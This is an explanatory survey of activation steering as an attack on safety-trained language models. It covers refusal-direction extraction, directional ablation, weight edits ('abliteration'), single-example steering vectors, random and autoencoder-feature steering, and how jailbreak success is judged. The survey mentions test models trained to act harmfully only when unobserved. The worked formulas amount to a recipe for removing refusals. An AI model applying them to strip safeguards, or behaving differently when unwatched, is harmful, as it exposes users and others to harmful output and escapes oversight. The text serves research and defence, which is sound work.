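# Activation steering as an attack on aligned language models, and whether alignment makes them easier to shift

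## Steering vectors, safety training and who can attack this way

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. Developers use it for purposes such as keeping a model's tone consistent or its output in a fixed format. The same kind of edit can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so attackers can use it against safety training. Researchers have not settled whether this attack undoes safety training or merely damages the model, whether safety-trained models are easier or harder to shift than the models they were made from, or whether a defence confined to a small part of the network can withstand it.

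### The residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

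Each layer updates this list by addition rather than overwriting it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles on the internals of such models, describes each attention and MLP layer as reading from a shared channel, called the residual stream, and adding its result back to it. If x is the activation entering a layer, a the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP block, then x + a + m leaves the layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token.

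Because each component adds its output to a running sum, a vector that someone adds at one layer stays in the sum unless a later component happens to add its opposite. Every later component receives the vector as part of its input.

### Safety training and refusal

A base model has only been through pretraining, where it learned to continue text. If asked for a phishing email, it may write one or add more requests like it, since both are plausible continuations. Developers then train it on examples of followed instructions and on preferences between answers to produce an aligned model, which answers requests but declines harmful ones. Alignment methods vary. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, some aligned by fine-tuning on examples and others by preference optimisation.

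Most steering studies measure refusal. It is close to a yes-or-no behaviour, it comes in stock phrases, and attackers want to remove it. But safety covers more than refusal. In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2024) aimed vectors at truthfulness, toxicity and bias as well as harmful compliance, and a model can become less truthful, more toxic or more biased while still refusing every harmful request.

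### Finding a direction

To steer refusal, an experimenter needs a direction in activation space that tracks it. The usual recipe runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at one layer and token position, and averages each set. Call the averages μ₁ (harmful) and μ₀ (harmless). The refusal direction is their difference, scaled to length one:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

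where ‖·‖ means the length of a vector. The name describes a use. Arditi and colleagues, whose experiments made the direction famous, caution that it might equally represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a neat meaning.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason to steer with a plain difference of averages instead of a more complex method. They consider pairs of activations, h₊ from an example that shows the wanted behaviour and h₋ from one that does not. The single vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² is the average of h₊ − h₋, since a mean always has the least average squared distance to the data. The obvious alternative, the direction along which the differences vary most, can be almost at right angles to the wanted shift. The theorem only concerns distances between activations, so the effect on the model's behaviour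 has to be tested by experiment. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, Im and Li got 90% accuracy by steering with the mean difference, 80% with a vector from a trained classifier and 64% with the direction of greatest variance.

### Adding, ablating and editing the weights

Activation addition puts a multiple of a steering vector into the stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the strength, and h′ is the activation that the rest of the model receives. When v = r, a positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative α pushes it away.

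Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r, and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

The formula requires r to have length one, so that the dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r. For example, if h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then r·h = 3 and h′ = (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4). This sets the first coordinate, which carried the refusal signal, to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

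Addition with α = −3 would also have turned this activation into (0, 4), but it would turn (5, 4) into (2, 4), leaving some of the signal, and (1, 4) into (−2, 4), overshooting zero. Ablation gives (0, 4) in all three cases and has no strength to tune. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and token position, and their measurements of prediction loss suggest that ablation disturbs the model less than addition does.

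An attacker can also write the ablation into the model permanently. Each component that adds to the residual stream does so through a matrix W of learned weights: it computes some internal vector z and writes Wz. Replace W by

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and rrᵀ is the matrix that extracts the part of a vector lying along r. The component now writes Wz − (r·Wz)r, which has no r part. In the two-dimensional example the edit simply sets the top row of W to zero. Do this for every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into their first activations, treat any constant terms the same way, and no component can put r into the sum. Arditi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ablating r at every step while the model runs. Hobbyists call the edit abliteration. It leaves a model file of the same size that needs no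 special software, so whoever downloads it gets a model with refusal already stripped out.

### One head or the whole stream

A global vector acts on the entire residual stream, at one or more layers and for every input. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compares five such methods. Some change activations at the layer where the experimenter found the direction, one accumulates changes over a series of layers, and one ablates the direction at every layer.

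A localised intervention changes only selected parts of the model. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) is the standard example. It ranks attention heads by how well they separate true from false statements, then shifts the outputs of only the top few to disturb the model less.

A local change can miss part of the refusal signal. Suppose that one head contributes (1, 2) of the activation (3, 4), and other components contribute the remaining (2, 2). Ablating r from that head alone changes its contribution to (0, 2) and the stream to (2, 4), so two thirds of the refusal signal survives. Ablating r from the stream removes all of the signal, regardless of which components contributed it.

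How much this matters in a real model depends on how many attention heads contribute to refusal, and the evidence is mixed. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that removing selected "safety heads" from Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b significantly raised the success of harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranks heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction and finds that masking a small subset bypasses refusal. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), by contrast, zeroing up to 20 safety heads flipped at most one refusal in each of three models, out of 39 in Mistral, 49 in LLaMA-3 and 50 in Gemma. Yet in one Mistral example, adversarial tokens that drew a single head's attention away from the safety prompt did produce compliance. Other heads may compensate for a missing head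 but not for one that receives the wrong input. The studies chose heads in different ways and used partly different models, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. The results are compatible with the distribution hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning changes how widely a behaviour is spread inside a model and so which interventions can affect it.

### Who can steer

All of these operations need access to the model's internals, which most users don't have. Whether a steering result represents a practical danger therefore depends on who is assumed to be steering the model.

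Anyone who has downloaded open weights can do everything described above. Wang and Shu assume an attacker who cannot afford to fine-tune, and who then offers the compromised model to others through a web service, an app or a model-sharing site. The people harmed may then be users who don't know the model was changed. The main attraction is the low cost. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model takes less than $5 of compute. They doubt that their method substantially changes the risk of open release, because people could already remove refusal from open models by fine-tuning. This seems fair. The attacker no longer needs a training run or a collection of harmful example answers.

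*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes its gradient-based attack as realistic for open-weight models but not applicable to closed interfaces. To steer a model on someone else's server, an attacker has to get into the process that runs it, and *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about steering attacks in general. An attacker with that access has other options too, but a steering vector is small and leaves the weights unchanged, so a check on the weight files would not detect it.

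An attacker doesn't need to break into the operator's system if the operator voluntarily installs a malicious steering vector. Platforms such as Hugging Face host ready-made vectors, and *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) considers a malicious one that passes as a useful plugin. Many of these plugins also come in file formats that can reconstruct arbitrary objects on loading, which is an ordinary software risk in addition to the steering.

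Operators can also weaken their own models by steering them for ordinary purposes. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might use to improve service, one to reduce needless refusals and the other to get answers in JSON, a structured data format. Both made the models easier to jailbreak, that is, to persuade to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, for an attacker who sees only the replies and cannot observe or alter the vector. This is probably the threat model to worry about for a closed model, because the person steering it is supposed to have that access.

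A user who can only type prompts cannot steer the model's activations directly, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a prompt almost surely cannot put the model into the same state as steering does. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one point lands on another with probability zero. Even a vector built to force a match at one token fails to match at the next. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu conclude that success at steering is no evidence that prompts can do the same.

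The theorem is about exact equality of internal states, but an attacker only needs a harmful answer, which a prompt can produce from a nearby state or a quite different one. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix, a nonsense string appended to harmful requests, strongly suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model. So a prompt can suppress the same direction that steering removes, at least in that one case. Mishra and colleagues are right that a steering result does not demonstrate a prompt vulnerability, though one may still exist.

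### Scoring an attack

Studies report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests with which the attacked model complies, according to a stated judge. For n requests q₁ to qₙ and one response yᵢ to each,

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(qᵢ, yᵢ)

where the judge J returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Many studies allow several responses per request and count the request as a success if any of them passes, which can inflate the figure enormously. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts. Arditi and colleagues avoid this by always taking the model's most probable next token, which gives one fixed answer per request.

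Judging whether an attack succeeded is the harder problem. The oldest method searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as a success. It is easy to run and repeatable, but it checks nothing else. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and gave them to three models. Keyword matching counted 144 successes out of 150, while a language model that graded the same attack for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness counted 4. The researchers read the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English.

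Model judges disagree with each other, so they are not simply stricter. In the same study, a classifier trained on human preferences counted no successes for an attack based on nested fictional scenes, while the grading model counted 56 out of 150. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, found gaps of about 30% between two recent safety judges on the same models. Judges disagree partly because they measure different things. A toxicity classifier, for example, flags offensive language that gives no useful help but passes a dangerous recipe written in neutral prose.

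*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six jailbreak judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one, mislabeled 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. On the harder dataset, which left out plain refusals, about a third of the responses that another widely used judge counted as successes were failures according to the human annotators. Both datasets are small, English-only and made up of responses to prompt attacks, so these error rates may not hold for steered models.

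Judge error does more than add noise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected score as

E[ASR] = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)

where p is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example two systems both have p = 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but its mistakes fall differently. One system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. A comparison between a base model and its aligned version is an obvious place for this to happen, since base models ramble in ways that a judge built for chat answers may misread.

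Steering makes the success of an attack harder to judge. Wang and Shu describe a trade-off in which a weak vector does not redirect the model, while too large an α makes its output incoherent. A keyword judge counts gibberish as a success because it contains no refusal. Trained judges can also make this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose classifier marked responses as harmful when they consisted only of unknown-word or end-of-text markers, until the researchers filtered them out.

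*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) instead uses a rubric that gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Gibberish gets 1 on both, so it scores zero, the same as a refusal. If a steered model refuses 40 of 100 requests, answers 20 harmfully and responds to 40 with nonsense, keyword matching gives a 60% success rate and an ideal rubric gives 20%. You can't tell from either figure that the vector broke the model on 40 requests. A defence could look strong under the rubric only because the steered model had stopped making sense.

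Evaluations therefore need to count incoherent output separately from refusals and harmful answers. Tests of general ability also help, because a jailbroken model may write fluently and still have become less competent. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found this to be common for prompt attacks. Arditi and colleagues ran their edited models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics for this reason, and said that every measure of coherence they used was flawed in some way.

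## Experiments that aim a vector at safety behaviour

### Copying an unaligned model

Wang and Shu first released the Trojan Activation Attack, an early attack of this kind, in 2023. It needs a second, unaligned model as a "teacher", such as the base version of the model under attack, and steers the aligned model's activations towards the teacher's. Both models process the same prompts, and the average difference between their activations becomes the steering vector. An automatic search picks the layer where the two models differ most, then a strength that shifts the behaviour without ruining the text.

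Wang and Shu attacked two instruction-tuned models on four kinds of behaviour. These are their results for open-ended prompts, before and after steering:

| Behaviour and test set | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 65.5% → 55.3% | 29.4% → 25.2% |
| Toxic answers (ToxiGen) | 2.7% → 83.0% | 35.3% → 94.4% |
| Mean sentiment towards social groups, from −1 to 1 (BOLD) | 0.669 → 0.232 | 0.331 → 0.168 |
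| Refusals of harmful requests (AdvBench) | 75.6% → 48.3% | 81.9% → 1.7% |

Each row uses a different scoring method. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded truthfulness, a hate-speech classifier graded toxicity, an automatic sentiment score served as a proxy for bias, and a search for refusal phrases detected refusals.

The toxicity result is the most convincing, because the classifier tested for toxic content and not just the absence of an apology. The bias result is weaker because, although Llama-2's sentiment gap between American actors and actresses grew from 0.035 to 0.093, sentiment towards both fell by more than 0.5, so the vector mostly made the model more negative about both groups.

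On harmful requests, the attack was not clearly better than a good prompt. GCG, a method that searches for a nonsense suffix to append to the request, brought Llama-2's refusals down to 16% and Vicuna's to 2%. The phrase search also counted about a quarter of Llama-2's answers as non-refusals before any steering, which makes the baseline look doubtful. Wang and Shu admit that some of the compliant output had little practical value. For example, when asked for code to write spam emails, the steered model produced poor code.

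Wang and Shu suggest that Llama-2 resisted better than Vicuna on truthfulness because of its better instruction tuning. Their results don't support this very well. With open-ended prompts, Llama-2 lost 10 points and Vicuna 4. Vicuna lost more only when the prompt offered two answers to choose between, 17 points against 11. The order also flips on harmful requests, where Llama-2's refusals fell by 53 points with the two-answer format and Vicuna's by 41. Because the order depends on the prompt format, these results are weak evidence of which model has the sturdier alignment.

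Only the truthfulness attack was tested on a large model. It lowered Llama-2-70B-Chat's score by 10 to 12 points, about the same drop as in the smaller versions.

### Why the causal claim needs both adding and ablating

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed steering vectors without a teacher. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the two sets' average activations at every layer and at several token positions. For each of 13 chat models, they kept the vector that worked best on a separate validation set, then tested it on that model in both directions.

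A direction computed as a difference of averages is only known to correlate with refusal. Harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and topic, so the direction could separate the two sets perfectly without affecting whether the model refuses. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to change the model's activations along that direction and see whether its refusals change.

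In the first test, Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction while the models responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before ablation. Afterwards they refused fewer, and Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect harmful content, flagged many of the answers as unsafe. In the second test, they added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing those. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

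Each test alone leaves another explanation open. If a model refuses when signal A *or* signal B is present, adding A triggers refusal, but ablating A does not prevent it, because B still works. If the model refuses only when A *and* B are both present, ablating A prevents refusal, but adding A to a harmless request does nothing. Both tests succeed only when A controls refusal by itself. The addition test is also evidence that ablation does not merely break the model, since a broken model would be unlikely to produce a fluent refusal with reasons on demand.

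The two tests don't establish what the direction represents. Both would give the same results if the direction represented harm and the model refused whatever looked harmful, and the yoga answer reads as if the model had mistaken the request for a dangerous one. The tests also don't show that safety training created the direction, which might already exist in the base model. Arditi and colleagues selected each vector because it did well at both tasks on the validation set, and they call their result an existence proof.

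They then compared the permanent version of the attack, with the ablation written into the weights, against other jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench. HarmBench's own classifier judged the answers. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | No attack | Ablation, default system prompt | Ablation, no system prompt | GCG suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
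| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not reported |

A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, and Llama-2's contains explicit safety rules. Anyone who holds the weights can delete it, so the figures without it are the relevant ones for that attacker. With its default prompt, Llama-2 70B gave a harmful answer to fewer than one request in twenty, even though ablation removes the direction at every layer and token. This matters for the theory because something other than that direction must have been keeping the answers harmless. Arditi and colleagues' further tests suggest that the wording of the prompt is not the whole explanation, and that model families may differ in how they respond to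 system-level instructions generally.

The attack did little damage to general ability. Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. Apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, every edited model stayed within the 99% confidence interval of its original score on these standard tests. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that the unedited models would refuse.

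### Splitting harm detection from refusal

The refusal direction might actually represent harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) looked for a separate direction for each and steered harmless instructions along each one. Steering along the refusal direction generally caused more refusals than steering along the harmfulness direction, which did not always cause refusal. This is consistent with language models detecting harm before determining whether to refuse.

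Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, built an attack on that idea. They estimate a "refusal execution" direction r from pairs of nearly identical requests, one harmful and one benign, and a "harm detection" direction d by contrasting harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones. At a single layer, the attack then replaces the activation h by

h′ = h − α(r·h)r − βd

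The first subtraction is directional ablation with adjustable strength α. Setting α = 1 removes the activation's component along r exactly, and a larger α reverses it. The second subtracts the same amount of d from every activation.

The reported results cover four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On AdvBench, with each model's official prompt template, the attack's success rate ranged from 80% for DeepSeek 7B to 96% for Llama-2 7B. A simplified template raised the Llama-2 rate to 97.88%. On HarmBench, success rates ranged from 82% to 92%. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses on both benchmarks. With vectors computed from only ten pairs of prompts, the success rate on Llama-2 was still 94%.

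Zhang and Sun claim 91.8% on Llama-2 7B against 22.6% for ordinary directional ablation, but the 22.6% was measured with Llama-2's safety prompt in place. Without that prompt the figures are 93.0% and 79.9%, and part of the remaining gap may come from a difference in judges, since the ablation figures come from HarmBench's classifier. For Qwen the lead is about 5 points, and even that may compare two generations of the model, because Zhang and Sun list only Qwen2.5 among their models, whereas Arditi and colleagues tested the original Qwen. The improvement is probably real but much smaller than Zhang and Sun claim.

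The evidence that both directions are needed is also mixed. On AdvBench, with the simplified template, removing r alone gave Llama-2 a 2% success rate, suppressing d alone gave 20%, and doing both gave 98%. The gap was smaller on HarmBench, where the same three interventions scored 67%, 49.5% and 95%. Acting at only one layer may also weaken the single-direction versions, because later layers can write the refusal signal back into the stream, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer.

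One more result bears on how separate the directions are. Zhang and Sun found that the order of the two steps matters enormously: subtracting d first and ablating r second cut success to 2%. Written out, the reversed order gives

h − βd − α(r·h)r + αβ(r·d)r

which differs from the original only in the last term. If r and d were at right angles, r·d would be zero and the order could make no difference. So the two directions overlap, and by enough to decide whether the attack works. This is not fatal to the theory, since two functions can use overlapping directions. But in both of the contrasts that produced the vectors, the harmful requests are also the ones that the model tends to refuse, so neither contrast isolates harm from refusal. The labels "detection" and "execution" remain a hypothesis.

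### Training a vector on one example

All of these attacks average over a collection of prompts. An attacker can instead train the vector v on a single harmful request x. Let p(y | x, v) be the probability that the model responds to x with completion y when v is added to its activations. Gradient descent adjusts v while the model's weights stay fixed, either to maximise p(y | x, v) where y is a compliant opening, or to minimise it where y is the refusal that the model would otherwise give.

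Surprisingly, a vector trained on one request can also work on others. Researchers trained 24 such vectors on Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model, and ran each on the HarmBench test set with HarmBench's classifier as judge. The best vector reached a 96.9% success rate, but results varied widely with the training example and only three vectors exceeded 70%. An attacker should therefore expect a lower rate from a single attempt.

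A second experiment partly addresses this worry. The researchers trained a single vector on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned it by reading the steered model's answers to a few validation requests, and only then ran it on the test set, where it scored 93.1%. Forcing the unsteered model to begin its answer with a cooperative phrase scored 30.0%, so the vector did more than make a cooperative opening likely. Both models are small, and these experiments don't show that one example is enough for a model with 70 billion parameters or more.

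The same method also worked on a behaviour other than refusal. The Poser testbed contains models that its developers trained to choose harmful options only when a scenario implies that nobody is watching. An earlier attempt to steer one of these models with a difference of averages failed the two-way test, because adding and subtracting the vector both produced harmful choices. But adding a vector trained on a single benign example turned 93.4% of benign choices harmful, and subtracting it turned 83.4% of harmful choices benign. Because the developers installed this behaviour deliberately, it may be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

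### Power seeking, sycophancy and the inverted U

Unlike refusal, most undesirable traits come in degrees. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate talk and odd punctuation to manipulation and narcissism. The steering vector for each behaviour was the average difference in activations between prompts that elicit that behaviour and prompts that elicit its opposite or a neutral response. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for trait strength, coherence and relevance to the question.

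Bas and Novak conclude that misaligned behaviours are among the easiest to steer. In their results they single out hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy, and they add deception only in their discussion. Hallucination scored over 60 points higher under steering than under a prompt that asked for it. They define steerability as improvement over prompting, which is an odd measure because a safety-trained model may ignore a prompt telling it to hallucinate, leaving steering a lot of room to improve. Averaged over all the misaligned behaviours, steering scored only slightly higher than prompting, 71.3 against 69.4. It did far worse than prompting at imitating public figures, 51.4 against 89.1. Their explanation is that a vector can amplify a tendency the model already has but cannot supply facts about a person such as Marie Curie.

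As steering strength increased, the trait score followed an inverted U, peaking at a low to moderate strength and then falling. Coherence and relevance dropped from the start and approached zero at high strengths.

The arithmetic of the residual stream suggests why. Most components of a model rescale their input to a standard size before they use it, so what counts is the direction of the activation and not its length. Take an activation h and a steering vector v, both of length one and at right angles to each other. After rescaling, the steered activation is

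(h + αv) / √(1 + α²)

and the part that still comes from h, with everything the model has worked out about the question, is 1/√(1 + α²). At α = 1 this is 0.71, at α = 3 it is 0.32, and at α = 10 it is 0.10. A strong enough vector leaves nearly the same activation whatever the user asked. The model can no longer answer, and text that has fallen apart doesn't express power seeking or anything else.

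An attacker's chance of getting a useful harmful answer is c(α)q(α), where c(α) is the chance that the model complies at steering strength α and q(α) is the chance that a compliant answer is any good. If c rises with α and q falls, this product peaks at an intermediate strength, but a judge that only checks for refusals measures c alone and so scores stronger steering as better. Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and about 80 for prompted answers.

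The peak is also hard to predict. The distance between the two average activations had almost no correlation with how well a vector worked (r = −0.045), though vectors computed from more examples tolerated higher strengths. These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model steered at one layer.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before the answer, so refusal can depend on that text as well as on the activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) separated the two influences using 100 harmful instructions that reasoning models refused. Steering worked better when the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering than when the experimenters held the original fixed, because the original contained the model's reasons for refusing. To measure the effect of the text by itself, they also switched steering off and gave the model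 a compliant chain of thought from a steered run. The paper concludes that the activations and the written reasoning jointly control refusal.

This complicates the single-direction account but offers little protection. An attacker who controls the model steers it from the first word of its reasoning, so the steering changes the chain of thought too. Researchers have also used steering to remove refusals on political topics from Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters, so the technique is not limited to small chat models.

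### From compliance to competent harm

A model can stop refusing harmful requests without giving harmful answers. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) measured how often this happens in recent open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Of the responses that a safety classifier did not label as refusals, HarmBench's classifier labelled only 75% harmful, and the safety classifier itself labelled 56% harmful. By HarmBench's labels, 17% of all responses were neither refusals nor harmful.

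Even "harmful" is a judgement about the content of a response. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a benchmark on which Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after somebody removed its refusals. The organisation behind the benchmark says it measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it.

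The gap is striking in Zhang and Sun's test of a variant that ablates both directions instead of ablating one and subtracting the other. On HarmBench, the variant had a 90% success rate on Llama-2 as judged by Llama Guard 3, close to the full attack's 95%. On StrongREJECT, whose rubric scores how specific and convincing an answer is, the variant averaged 0.045 out of 1 and the full attack 0.784. The two benchmarks use different requests, so the comparison is not exact, but it looks very much as if Llama Guard 3 was passing answers that StrongREJECT would score close to zero.

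Agents offer a more direct test. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps by calling software tools, and it has to get the steps right to do any damage. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers calibrate additive steering almost entirely on single chat exchanges, so it might not have carried over to agents.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) ablated refusal in tool-using models and scored their tool calls instead of their text. A program counted the unsafe calls made in response to 200 harmful requests, so a model that objected in its text but still made an unsafe call counted as complying. The study points out that this count can be misleading. Gemma's result could be mistaken for a gain in safety, but the ablated model was producing degenerate output and had lost the ability to act.

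*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, December 2026) provides the best evidence that steering can leave an agent both willing and able to carry out harmful tasks. It applied refusal steering to four open-weight model families with quite different architectures and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require tools. Steering cut refusal rates from between 29% and 85% to between 0% and 3%. Completion of the harmful tasks reached 73% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the largest named model in any of these attack experiments.

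At least one model family refused only 29% of the tasks before steering, so steering had much less safety behaviour to remove there than the top of the range suggests. The meaning of the refusal rates also depends on how runs are scored. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), which also uses AgentHarm, has a language model read each of the agent's messages and counts a run as refused if any message is a refusal. Under a rule like that, a rate of 0% to 3% would mean that the models hardly ever refused at any step.

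The completion figure is more informative, because an incoherent model cannot finish a multi-step task. Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues also found that general knowledge, function-calling accuracy and knowledge of hazardous procedures largely survived the steering. These results differ sharply from the collapse in *Behavior Beyond Text* and the halved coherence in Bas and Novak's averages. The studies used different methods and models, and the damage from steering evidently varies with them, so a defender cannot count on it.

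Three of the four families also kept their resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. This suggests that refusing the user and ignoring a stranger's instructions depend on at least partly different mechanisms, so a vector that removes one need not remove the other. It also benefits the attacker, who gets an agent that accepts any task and is still hard for others to hijack.

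However, steering does not make a model more capable than it was. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a much more expensive attack than adding a vector. The trained model still underperformed o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its "High" capability threshold for biological risk. An attacker who only removes gpt-oss's refusals should expect no more capability than that. The limit will be higher for any more capable model whose developer releases the weights.

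## Experiments in which random or harmless vectors break safety

The attacks described so far used vectors built or trained to change a chosen behaviour. A model can also stop refusing when it is steered with a random vector, or with one that represents something harmless, such as brand identity. People who steer a model for ordinary reasons may therefore cause this by accident. These failures also raise the question of whether safety training is fragile only in particular directions or fails whenever something disturbs the model enough.

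### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They set the strength relative to the model's own activations:

h′ = h + cμv

Here v is a random vector of length one, μ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and c is the strength. At c = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation. The models responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and a language model judged the answers. The judge was told to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe, so such text should not have inflated the results. When people checked 100 answers that the judge had called unsafe, they disagreed with the judge on 6.

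*The Rogue Scalpel* reports in its abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The first version, from September 2025, gave a range of 2% to 27%. Weaker steering probably explains most of the difference. The first version's main tests added vectors one and a half to two times as long as the average activation, while tests in the later version used vectors half to three quarters as long. The 27% figure also covered only one category, malware and hacking requests to Llama-3-8B. Across all categories, that model complied 17% of the time.

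The interpretation of these results depends on the steering strength, c. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given activation, so the rescaling arithmetic behind the inverted U applies here too. At c = 2, rescaling gives the original activation a weight of 0.45 and the noise a weight of 0.89, so the noise outweighs everything the model has computed about the request. At c = 0.75, the weights are 0.80 and 0.60, so the original activation still outweighs the noise.

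The models also complied with some harmful requests at the weaker settings. Of 1,000 random vectors, 387 made Llama-3.1-8B comply with at least five of the 100 requests, and 313 made Qwen2.5-7B do so. But a vector that worked on one request usually failed on others, even within the same category of harm. Someone who picks one random vector and one harmful request will probably still get a refusal.

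### Features from sparse autoencoders

Developers don't normally steer with noise. One common source of meaningful vectors is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. It computes

z = TopK(Wₑᵀh), ĥ = W_d z

where Wₑ and W_d are learned matrices, TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h. Since only a few entries of z are active at a time, each entry tends to respond to a recognisable concept, such as Python code. Researchers call these entries features. Each feature has its own column in W_d, which is a direction in activation space, and adding that column to the residual stream should make the concept more prominent in the model's output.

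Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features from a public autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, which the company Goodfire had built for interpretable control of the model. Of these, 353 made the model comply with at least five of the 100 harmful requests, and the most effective one did so for 35. In the first version of the study, the figures were 668 and 49. The most effective features included ones labelled "brand identity" and "physical positioning". When the researchers applied the brand identity feature through Goodfire's public interface at its default settings, the model wrote disclaimers or fictional framings and then complied. They give only a handful of these answers as examples, and they chose the feature because it worked well, so the results show that the failure can occur in a real product but not how often.

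The first version claimed that these features were 2 to 4 percentage points more dangerous than random vectors. The ICLR abstract calls their potential only "comparable", which fits the counts on Llama-3.1-8B (353 features and 387 random vectors). So there is little reason to think that a feature breaks refusal because of its meaning. A developer can't tell from the label "brand identity" that the vector is risky, and because each feature breaks refusal on different requests, a safety test on a few dozen requests can easily miss the ones that fail.

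Vectors for languages had similar side effects. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards Russian with a difference of average activations raised harmful compliance to 12.4%, while steering it towards Arabic raised it to only 0.9%. This ordering is hard to predict from the languages themselves, and it may well be different in another model.

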